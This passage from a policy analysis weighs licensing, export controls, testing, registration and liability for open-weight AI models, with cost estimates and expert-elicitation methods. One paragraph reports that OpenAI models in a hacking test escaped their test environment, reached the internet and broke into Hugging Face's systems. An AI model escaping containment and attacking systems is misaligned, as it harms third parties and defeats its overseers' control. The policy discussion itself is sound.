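Licence terms probably work best against large companies, whose lawyers read them and which have much to lose from a lawsuit. Meta could easily identify the few companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A regulator could therefore ask developers to include a term requiring commercial product builders to report incidents. But the trend is towards fewer conditions. In May the Linux Foundation published OpenMDW 1.1, a standard set of terms that Nvidia has adopted and that requires little beyond attribution. Users lose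 their rights under it if they sue over patents or copyright in the model, but not if they use the model dangerously.

### Where export controls can work

A national licence does not bind foreign developers, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Some American officials and researchers have looked to export controls instead. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints."

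Publication has been a poor point at which to control open-weight models. The Biden-era rule on model weights, which the government rescinded in May 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but it did not cover weights that a developer had already published. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explained that this would have excluded many open-weight models, depending on their release terms. A developer could thus have escaped the control by publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse. Cheung and Wang report that nothing has replaced the rule, and that Chinese legal scholars think uploads to Hugging Face still count as publication under American law.

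The United States had a similar experience with encryption software in the 1990s. According to an account cited by CEPA, a think tank, the Clinton administration loosened its controls in 1996, when it was clear that they had made innocent internet users abroad less secure and damaged American competitiveness, with little evidence of success. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mostly protects people, whereas a model that can help make a virus may do far more harm. But both are easy to copy, and an article in Just Security predicts that controls on open-source models would be "porous and ineffective" for similar reasons. It recommends that policymakers instead assess each model's risk and choose a suitable form of release, which is also the aim of a licence based on risk tiers.

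Export controls seem more useful before a model's weights are published than after. A company refused a licence could send the weights to a foreign affiliate to publish, and an export control could forbid that transfer. It would do less to stop employees from taking their knowledge to a foreign competitor.

Chips are another possible chokepoint because they are physical goods that officials can count. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that American chip controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. AISI's hacking tests suggest that Chinese models' capabilities lag by much less.

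However, chip controls may also encourage open release. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. If they publish the weights, customers can run the model on other machines. The controls may therefore delay a dangerous Chinese model but make its developer more likely to publish it.

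### The American debate over Chinese models

According to Cheung and Wang, the discussion in Washington had shifted by July 2026 towards banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that show where a model comes from. These measures could serve two different aims: protecting American organisations from hidden faults or dependence on a Chinese supplier, and keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states.

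A ban could help with the first aim, because banks and power companies generally obey the law, but it would do little for the second. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that a review has no force unless the government bans the models that fail it, and quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that bad actors abroad would download them anyway. MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison is fair for impulsive or unskilled offenders, whom a small obstacle may stop, but weaker for determined ones, because a gun has to be made and smuggled, while copying a model costs almost nothing.

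Existing restrictions on Chinese AI mostly concern hosted services. Germany's data protection authority found that DeepSeek's app unlawfully sent users' data to China and asked Apple and Google to remove it. Italy blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, and Australia and several American agencies barred the app from official devices. As the Atlantic Council notes, a model run on the user's own hardware sends no data anywhere, so these measures do not address it.

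In an August commentary, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, advises against either banning Chinese models or ignoring their risks. It wants the government to gather better evidence on those risks while acting directly to weaken China's AI developers. Anthropic likewise thinks the military danger does not depend on whether a Chinese model has open weights or whether American businesses use it, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. That is plausible, but a licence for public release would not cover such a model, so this concern supports chip controls and better intelligence.

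Labels are easier to defend as proportionate than a general ban because they cost little and help buyers who care about a model's origin. A ban limited to sensitive uses, such as military systems, could be justified without evidence that the model helps criminals. A ban on all business use would deprive small firms of some of the cheapest capable models without making the weights any harder for attackers to get.

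### What Chinese law requires

China already regulates AI services in detail. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must keep prohibited content out of its answers and use lawfully obtained training data. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The rules do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they apply more easily to a chatbot service there than to model weights downloaded in another country.

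Webster describes Beijing's policy on open weights as undecided. In July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", which some observers took as full support for open releases, but in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably did not think the models' risks unacceptable. Open releases also bring Chinese companies attention, investment and cloud customers, and undercut expensive American models.

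Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change Beijing's mind, because the authorities watch the Chinese internet closely and the largest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A serious threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems more likely to do so. When Webster wrote, British and American testers had found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's December result for Kimi K3.1 Pro makes that finding less reassuring.

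Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would file general-purpose technology with a regulator. Strategic technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core national-security technology would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the release of weights that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the ban on weights that could help find weaknesses might cover nearly every good coding model, including those people use to defend computer systems.

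Chinese officials have been considering similar options. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The table combines accounts from AsiaOne, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

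| Technology or form of access | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign access through websites, apps or a developer's servers | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| Other open-source exports | Simplified licensing |
| Tools that discover software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Tools that generate malicious code | Prohibited |
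| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Prohibited |

The draft treats hosted access more leniently than the transfer of a model, as a proportionate rule should. Its effect on new open-weight models depends on whether uploading the weights counts as an export. The weights are not yet public when a developer decides to upload them. If the final rules treat the upload as an export, China will have a form of licence for open weights that binds the companies publishing the strongest models. If the rules treat it as making the technology public, most releases could continue as before.

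The consultation was due to close on 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public that same month, so the proposal did not immediately end open releases.

### Countries that build on these models

Any change in China's policy on open-weight models would affect many other governments. CNAS's October paper, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, considers what such a change would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. CNAS sees the draft controls as a sign of a possible shift in China's longtime support for open-weight models.

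Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* uses an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, which gives an idea of how many projects might be affected. Fifty of these are language models, and 40 disclose how their developers built them. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 were built from scratch, and four did both, so 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on someone else's weights. Singapore's national AI programme and Rio de Janeiro's city government have both built on Qwen, a Chinese model, though the weights other projects use need not be Chinese.

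A second article in Lawfare compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network, which a Chinese supplier built. The government was left with so little bargaining power that it had to bring in a second Chinese supplier to regain some. Dependence on open weights is milder because, if Beijing stopped new releases, Rio could keep its present model and would have to pay to switch only when it needed a better one.

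American restrictions can increase this dependence. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) lists an "erratic export controls strategy" among the problems facing Washington's effort to export American AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic, and advertised it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run. Z.ai must have built the model well before the order, so the timing does not show that the controls caused the release. But the controls made Z.ai's sales pitch more convincing.

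### How much delay a refusal buys

Suppose American officials refuse a licence on 1 March for a model that would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster. The added risk creates an expected loss of $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. If a Chinese company publishes an equivalent model on 1 August and nobody evades the refusal before then, the refusal prevents about $417 million in expected losses over those five months. In the earlier example, compliance and delay cost $105 million, so the refusal would still be worthwhile.

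| Equivalent appears after | Expected harm avoided | Share of three years' added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $83 million | 3% |
| 5 months | $417 million | 14% |
| 12 months | $1 billion | 33% |

The earlier example also assumed that a licence prevents 30% of the added risk. A refusal would have to delay access by nearly 11 months to prevent that much risk over three years. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months suggests a much shorter delay, and an even shorter one if the refused model was already behind the frontier.

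R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that such delays may last only weeks. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, obtained comparable results with older open-weight models. But finding individual flaws is only part of an attack, and AISI's longer hacking tests still showed a gap of several months. The length of the delay therefore depends on which ability officials are worried about.

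What defenders do in the meantime also matters. If selected defenders could use the refused model through its developer's servers and halved the added risk by August, they would avoid another $500 million of expected harm over the following year, more than the refusal alone would achieve. Reducing the risk this quickly is more realistic for hacking, where companies can repair software within months, than for biology, where a new vaccine or better hospital ventilation may take years.

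Officials should reconsider the refusal when the Chinese model appears, because keeping it would then mainly protect a foreign competitor. A refusal would last longer if Beijing also held back models with those abilities. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which they could use to warn each other about a dangerous model before developers in either country publish it.

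## What licensing costs and whether lighter rules would do

Refusing a licence to one dangerous model may delay harm by a few months, but licensing burdens every applicant, including those whose models are harmless. A licensing requirement fails the necessity step if a lighter rule would prevent as much harm, and it fails the balance step if its burdens outweigh the protection it provides. Both steps need figures for these burdens, but nobody has measured most of the ones people cite.

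### Compliance and delay

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it estimated the cost of the most demanding version of the AI Act's duties then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need an outside evaluation and five extra staff, on San Francisco salaries, for at least three months.

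| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1.4 million |
| Share of the developer's investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in training compute raises compliance costs by only about 70%, so the burden is proportionally heaviest for the smallest models. The percentages are also based on a rich developer. At 10^24 FLOP, the investment of €61 million includes buying the chips and paying €41 million in salaries, half of OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022. A start-up could instead rent the chips for about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. If it spent another $5 million on staff, the same compliance work would add about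 16% to its costs.

That is close to the upper limit of 17% in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which also cites a cost of €7,500 for assessing one high-risk system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) puts compliance costs for some systems as high as €400,000, and warns that such costs encourage companies to obey the letter of the law while evading its purpose. These figures are forecasts, mostly for finished products in sensitive fields, so they are a weak guide to the cost of licensing a model.

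A licence for open weights would also require the worst-case fine-tuning test, which costs roughly $1.3 million to $10 million. Developers would have to pay for that test under mandatory testing too, so licensing would add only the wait for a decision.

Licensing delays have been measured for drugs. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review a new drug between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, possibly because the agency accepted less evidence. Even 10.1 months is longer than AISI estimates open models trail closed ones at hacking. OpenAI waited only 12 days over GPT-5.6, but one case under a voluntary programme is poor evidence of how long a busy licensing office would take. Nobody has measured how much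 users lose when a model is delayed by a month.

### Fewer competitors and less research

Guha and colleagues fear that a licence would shut out smaller developers and leave the market to a few large companies. They cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and another that found makers of novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. Both findings are consistent with this concern, but neither shows that licensing caused the lack of competition. The drug figure includes the cost of research, much of which a company would need to do even without a regulator.

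Evidence from licensed occupations is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in the occupations it covered, while some studies of health care found that service improved.

In AI, the cost of training already keeps most companies out. The Future Society counted only six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP in late 2023, when no licence existed. Claims about how many more a licence would deter are assertions without evidence.

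Refusing to license an open-weight model removes more competition than refusing to license a hosted one, because the market loses both the developer and the companies that would have competed to host its model. Any company with servers can offer a published model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of the computing.

Nobody has measured the loss to safety research either, although the argument that there would be one is plausible. Guha and colleagues point to OSS-Fuzz, a project that scans hundreds of open-source programs and has found more than 30,000 problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

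The models from *Deep Ignorance* show how researchers benefit from open weights, since another team could re-examine them and dispute the original finding about tamper resistance. But those models were small, and no trigger under discussion would cover them. A narrow trigger would hinder only research that needs the most capable weights, and supervised access could make up for some of that loss.

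### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, amid talk of a ban on Chinese open models, more than 200 companies and organisations defended open weights in an open letter hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

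The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, so that they can rehearse attacks and repair weaknesses. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They would tie protections to demonstrated harms, and they warn against "premature restrictions".

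An incident that month supports part of their case. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI ran a hacking test on its own models after reducing how often they refused requests. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but its defenders were using commercial models that restricted the abilities they needed. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem.

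Keeping the weights closed did not prevent this attack, and restrictions on commercial models hampered the victim. That does not mean everyone should have the weights, because vetted defenders could get unrestricted access to hosted models instead. Mishcon de Reya itself suggests tiered access with real accountability.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that broad access might just as easily favour attackers. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defences would take years to deploy even in the best case. He wants both open and closed models to be rigorously tested before release to settle such questions, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thinks testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

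A good test can measure what a model can do for the person who has it, but not whether defenders gain more than attackers, because that also depends on how fast software companies and hospitals respond. The signatories seem to have the stronger case on hacking, where defenders can respond quickly, and Amodei has the stronger case on biology.

Neither side wants a ban, but the signatories prefer to wait for demonstrated harms before acting, while Amodei would test first. Waiting is reasonable for everyday misuse, but for a harm on the scale of an epidemic, it would mean acting after the weights had spread.

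### Whether closed-model companies gain

Critics see self-interest in Amodei's position. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, argues that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing everything that makes open models useful and notes that it has never released one. Mishcon de Reya considers the security argument sound in principle but notes that a rich laboratory can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small open-source team.

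The letter's supporters have interests too. Nvidia, which organised it, sells the chips that open models run on, and several other signatories rent out computers. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign.

Anthropic has also supported rules that would burden it. Axios reports that it backed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent testing every six months, public reports and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. This counts against the simplest form of the regulatory capture charge, though a company can favour rules that its competitors cannot afford to follow.

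Amodei answers the charge by proposing to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Some laws already have broadly similar exemptions, such as California's revenue test and New York's exclusion of universities.

An exemption based on capability would protect hobbyists, most researchers and companies well behind the frontier, but a small company would lose it just as its open model became good enough to compete with closed ones. An exemption based on revenue would protect that company, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The objection about regulatory capture therefore still applies, though more narrowly. Public funding for small developers' tests would address much of it, provided that AI companies did not set the thresholds themselves.

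### What each rule needs to work

Guha and colleagues judge a proposed rule by whether it would reduce the harm it targets and whether developers and officials could carry it out. Both tests are hard for licensing to meet. Officials must write standards in advance for models with no fixed purpose and recruit scarce experts to apply them. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, but each has a known use. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that setting up the agency and its criteria would take months, if not years.

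Updates are easier to license for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A hosted model may change every few weeks, and officials must decide which changes need a new licence. A developer cannot alter copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so each new version is a separate release that officials can identify.

**Mandatory testing without a veto** needs agreed tests and evaluators who do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Guha and colleagues describe the AI auditing industry as still in its infancy. They also warn that mandatory testing becomes licensing in practice if officials must review the results before release. Without that review, a developer can still release the model despite alarming results.

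Registration is cheaper and quicker than licensing. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have required developers of the most advanced models to report every quarter on their training plans for the next six months, who held the model weights, how the developers protected those weights and what their safety tests had found. The department had already sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, less than three months after the presidential order that called for one.

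The department estimated that its rule would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three industry groups considered this far too low, and that one chief executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. A Californian government estimate used a rate of about $100 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, 333 hours would cost about $33,000, and the executive's lowest figure is about 17 times that.

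Rinehart also asked three chatbots for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) gives a range of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for New York's bill, which at the time included outside audits. These figures are simulations, not measurements, but official estimates are not reliable either. Federal auditors found one that was too low by as much as $270 million. Even so, every estimate for registration is below the likely cost of a full worst-case test. But registration prevents no harm unless officials act on the information.

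**Liability** requires a court to connect the harm to the developer's carelessness. Mishcon de Reya finds no precedent for holding a company negligent because its open-weight model later enabled a large attack. Liability also works badly when the damage exceeds what the developer is worth. If a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to cover a disaster of that size.

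**The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour** would exempt leading laboratories from antitrust law if they promise to publish strong open-weight models at predictable intervals. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories have asked Congress for such an exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Despite its name, the safe harbour would not protect open developers from lawsuits over misuse.

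The antitrust exemption that AI companies have requested is disputed. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the exemption would let companies coordinate a slowdown in development, and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging".

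The trade could increase the supply of tested American open models. But it would do little to prevent a dangerous release, because only laboratories that wanted the exemption would join. A start-up or a Chinese developer with nothing to gain from the exemption could publish as before.

Spending on defences does not require agreement about models. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard limits on making weapons include expertise, laboratory access, materials, the screening of DNA orders and detection. Guha and colleagues suggest investigating DNA suppliers outside the industry's screening consortium. They reason that if open models are likely to multiply faster than laboratories able to make pathogens, governments should concentrate on the laboratories.

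Part of their evidence is dated. They found that browsing Wikipedia gave much the same pointers as chatbots gave students in a 2023 experiment, but later models have matched top virologists at troubleshooting. Lack of expertise is therefore the limit that AI seems most likely to weaken, which makes the physical limits more important. Screening also works against people who use foreign models or ones already released, but it fails if an attacker can find a supplier that does not screen.

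The table compares the options. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Rule | Harm it could prevent | Main cost | How soon it could start | Whether mistakes are reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Harm from a dangerous release, until equivalent weights appear | Testing, and a wait for each applicant | A year or more | Officials can correct a refusal but not an approval |
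| Mandatory testing without a veto | Harm from releases that developers abandon after bad results | Up to $10 million per full test | Several months | No, once the weights are public |
| Registration | None directly, though it warns officials | Up to about $800,000 a year per company | About three months | Yes, apart from the wasted paperwork |
| Liability | Harm from carelessness by companies with enough to lose | Insurance and lawsuits | Now in principle, but precedents take years | Courts can award money but cannot undo the harm |
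| Antitrust safe harbour | Harm from untested releases by laboratories that join | Weaker competition | After Congress acts | Congress can end the exemption but not recall weights |
| Defences | Attacks that use any model, including foreign ones | Public money, with no reliable total | Months for software, years for some biological defences | Mostly, since the equipment remains useful |

### When a licence is worth the extra cost

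Suppose 15 models a year exceed the compute trigger. Testing each one costs $5 million, and waiting for a decision costs each developer and its users $100 million. One of the models is as dangerous as the one in the liability example, and refusing to license it would prevent 30% of the expected damage, or $300 million.

If all 15 models must wait for a licence, the regime costs $1.575 billion and fails the balance step badly. The cost falls to $175 million, and the regime passes, if all 15 are tested but only the dangerous one has to wait. If the tests also flag one harmless model, the regime still passes by $25 million, but it fails if they flag two. To pass, a licensing regime therefore has to exempt most of the models it tests from the wait, and its tests have to be fairly accurate.

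Whether a licence is better than mandatory testing without a veto depends on what developers do with bad results. In a case with one dangerous model and one false alarm, the licence delays the harmless model at a cost of $100 million. If the developer of the dangerous model would have held it back anyway, the licence has no benefit to offset that cost. If the developer would have published it, the licence has a net benefit of $200 million, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of delaying that model. The licence is the better choice only if the developer was more likely than not to publish.

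Licensing is easier to justify when the danger is greater. Refusing to license the first open model that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza would prevent an estimated $2.85 billion in expected harm, so the licence would be worthwhile if there was at least a 4% chance that the developer would ignore its test results.

There is little evidence on how likely that is. Moonshot AI reportedly weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, which suggests some restraint. But DeepSeek and Alibaba released their rivals to gpt-oss without comparable evaluations, so they had no such results to give them a reason to hold back.

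A licence is better than the lighter rules under these conditions:

- A worst-case test shows that the model could contribute to a very large harm.
- Nobody has published equivalent weights or is likely to do so within a few months.
- There is a real chance that the developer would publish despite the result.
- Defences cannot be ready before the weights come out.
- The tests raise few false alarms, and officials can decide within about three months.

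The first open model that gave novices substantial help in making a virus could meet all five, if officials had a test good enough to recognise it. Most hacking models would probably fail the second or the fourth, because competitors catch up within months and companies can fix much of their software in that time. For those models, compulsory testing and early access for defenders should prevent most of the harm that a licence would, without making every developer wait for permission.

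## Outside experts as drafters of the rules

Officials need to recognise dangerous models to license them sensibly, but few know enough virology or machine learning to write tests that identify them. Governments have therefore asked outside experts to draft AI rules or advise the people who do. Experts can supply facts and estimates, but they have no special authority over how much danger the public should accept. Much of the difficulty with expert drafting comes from confusing technical estimates with judgments about acceptable danger.

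### Facts and acceptable risk

A licensing law depends on several questions that experts are best placed to answer: what a model can do after someone has fine-tuned it, how likely a particular harm is, and whether a test can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Experts may disagree about all of these, but evidence can show who was right. For example, the laboratory trial with 153 novices measured how much 2025 models helped beginners, and most experts who had predicted the result were far off.

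No experiment can show whether an added yearly risk of 0.035 percentage points is acceptable. That figure came from comparing expected deaths and damage with the cost of testing and delay, so it depends on how much a society would pay to avoid a death and how much weight it gives to the hospitals and small firms that would have to wait. A virologist's opinion on these two questions should count for no more than a nurse's.

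The US National Research Council's 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* advised agencies to keep risk assessment, which estimates a danger, distinct from risk management, which decides what to do about it. In practice the two overlap. The size of a safety margin depends partly on how much test scores vary, which is a matter of fact, and partly on whether wrongly allowing a release is worse than wrongly refusing one, which is a value judgment. Likewise, assuming that an attacker has $1 million is partly a forecast about criminals and partly a choice about which criminals the law should guard against.

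Experts can present options and let legislators choose between them. For example, they might report that a 10-point margin would miss one dangerous model in ten and delay one harmless model a year, while a 20-point margin would miss one in fifty and delay four a year.

More than 100 experts wrote this year's international scientific assessment of AI safety, and according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, they made no specific policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for more than 30 countries and international bodies to nominate advisers to the project. The drafters of a licensing law, however, must choose numbers, and they have little to copy from because *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

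### Turning opinions into a tier boundary

Suppose legislators have set the limit at 0.035 points of added yearly risk. Experts then have to say which test result corresponds to it. If they discuss the question around a table, the most senior or talkative person may sway the others. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to prevent this:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same precisely worded question, and each one privately returns an estimate with reasons.
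2. The facilitator circulates all the estimates and reasons without names.
3. Each expert revises the estimate or explains why it should stand.
4. The facilitator repeats the exercise until the answers stop moving, then reports the median and the remaining spread.

In an early RAND exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American munitions production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but the range narrowed greatly over five rounds. Such agreement does not prove accuracy, because people may move towards the median just to avoid standing out.

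Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out a method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty well. The experts first answer questions to which the facilitator knows the answers and they do not. For each one they give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. If an expert's uncertainty is realistic, 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% in its lower half, 45% in its upper half and 5% above it. The calibration score measures how well the actual results fit this pattern:

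**calibration = probability that χ² with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)**

Here N is the number of questions, p is the expected share of answers in each of the four groups, and s is the actual share. The score is close to 1 for a good fit and close to 0 for a bad one. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off, often 0.05.

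In the invented example below, three experts have each answered ten such questions. They then estimate how much an open model would add to the yearly probability of a major epidemic if it raised novices' success rate at making a virus by 5 percentage points.

| Expert | True answers inside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimated added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 67% | 0.02 points |
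| B | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% | 0.20 points |
| C | 8 of 10 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 33% | 0.05 points |

Cooke's method gives B no weight because B gives precise answers that are usually wrong. A simple average of the three estimates is 0.09 points, well above the limit, so the model would need a licence. Cooke's weights give 0.03 points, which is below the limit. If risk rises in proportion to novices' success, the licence boundary is a gain of 1.9 percentage points under the simple average and 5.8 under Cooke's method. If a Delphi exercise instead moved A up to 0.03 and B down to 0.08, the median would be 0.05 and the boundary would be 3.5 percentage points.

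The choice of method therefore moves the boundary by a factor of three, although the legislators' limit has not changed. Officials should choose the method before they see the estimates. Otherwise, they could pick whichever method gives the answer they want.

The evidence for Cooke's method is fairly good. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested it on 33 studies by holding back some of the questions with known answers, and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of them. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in an earlier, smaller set of studies. The harder problem for AI is finding questions with known answers that resemble the real one, since no AI-enabled epidemic has happened. Laboratory trials can provide a few. The trial with novices would have separated the good judges from the bad, but it can't be used for this now that its result is public. Officials should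 collect predictions from their advisers before every such trial.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets out duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a code of practice explains how developers can fulfil them. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and had 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the international safety report, and Markus Anderljung, who was first author on the 2023 paper that set out the case for licensing.

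The chairs ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up, including developers, academics, campaigners and rights holders. They first met on 30 September 2024 and commented in writing on three drafts, published in November, December and March. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

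The drafters adapted the code to open models in several ways. By the third draft, the transparency chapter exempted certain open-source models, in line with the Act. The final safety chapter requires developers to protect weights against theft only until they publish them. A model needs no such protection if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public, a simple test of marginal risk. Evaluators must also try to get as much out of a model as a realistic misuser could, which for open weights should mean testing altered versions.

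The drafters mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer that signs the safety chapter has to define its own risk tiers in measurable terms, say which tier would be unacceptable, and explain why. The AI Office can object. The drafters may have had no other choice, since they were unelected, had nine months, and had no instruction from legislators about how many expected deaths were too many. But this lets two companies set different limits for the same danger. A licensing office could not work this way, because applicants would be setting the standard they had to meet.

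Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly sent written comments and voted on which questions the chairs should answer in large online meetings. The two groups also criticised the third draft for making it optional to assess some risks, including discrimination.

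The chairs had good reason to meet developers separately on questions of fact, since only developers know how they test and secure their models. But developers have no more right than a patients' group to be heard on which harms matter. Publishing notes of the workshops would have helped outsiders see which questions the companies discussed. Developers' access to the chairs did not guarantee their agreement. Meta refused to sign the finished code, saying that it went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

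### California's two expert reports

California has consulted experts twice, in different ways. Governor Gavin Newsom formed the first group in autumn 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill he thought would hold back innovation, CalMatters reported. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. They released a draft in March 2025 and invited comments from academics, experts and others, according to the Governor of California (2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed in June.

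The group mostly kept to the role of experts. It reviewed empirical research, historical cases and simulations, and recommended greater transparency, independent scrutiny, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It did not propose licensing, and *California takes another crack at regulating AI* quotes a passage stating that the group argued neither for nor against any particular law. The group added that in the three months since its draft, evidence had grown that models that reason step by step could contribute to the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

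Legislators then made the political choices. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers, as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations with a light touch. Another Assembly analysis notes that, to address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The experts' argument for outside scrutiny therefore had limited effect at first, but voters could see who had decided against it.

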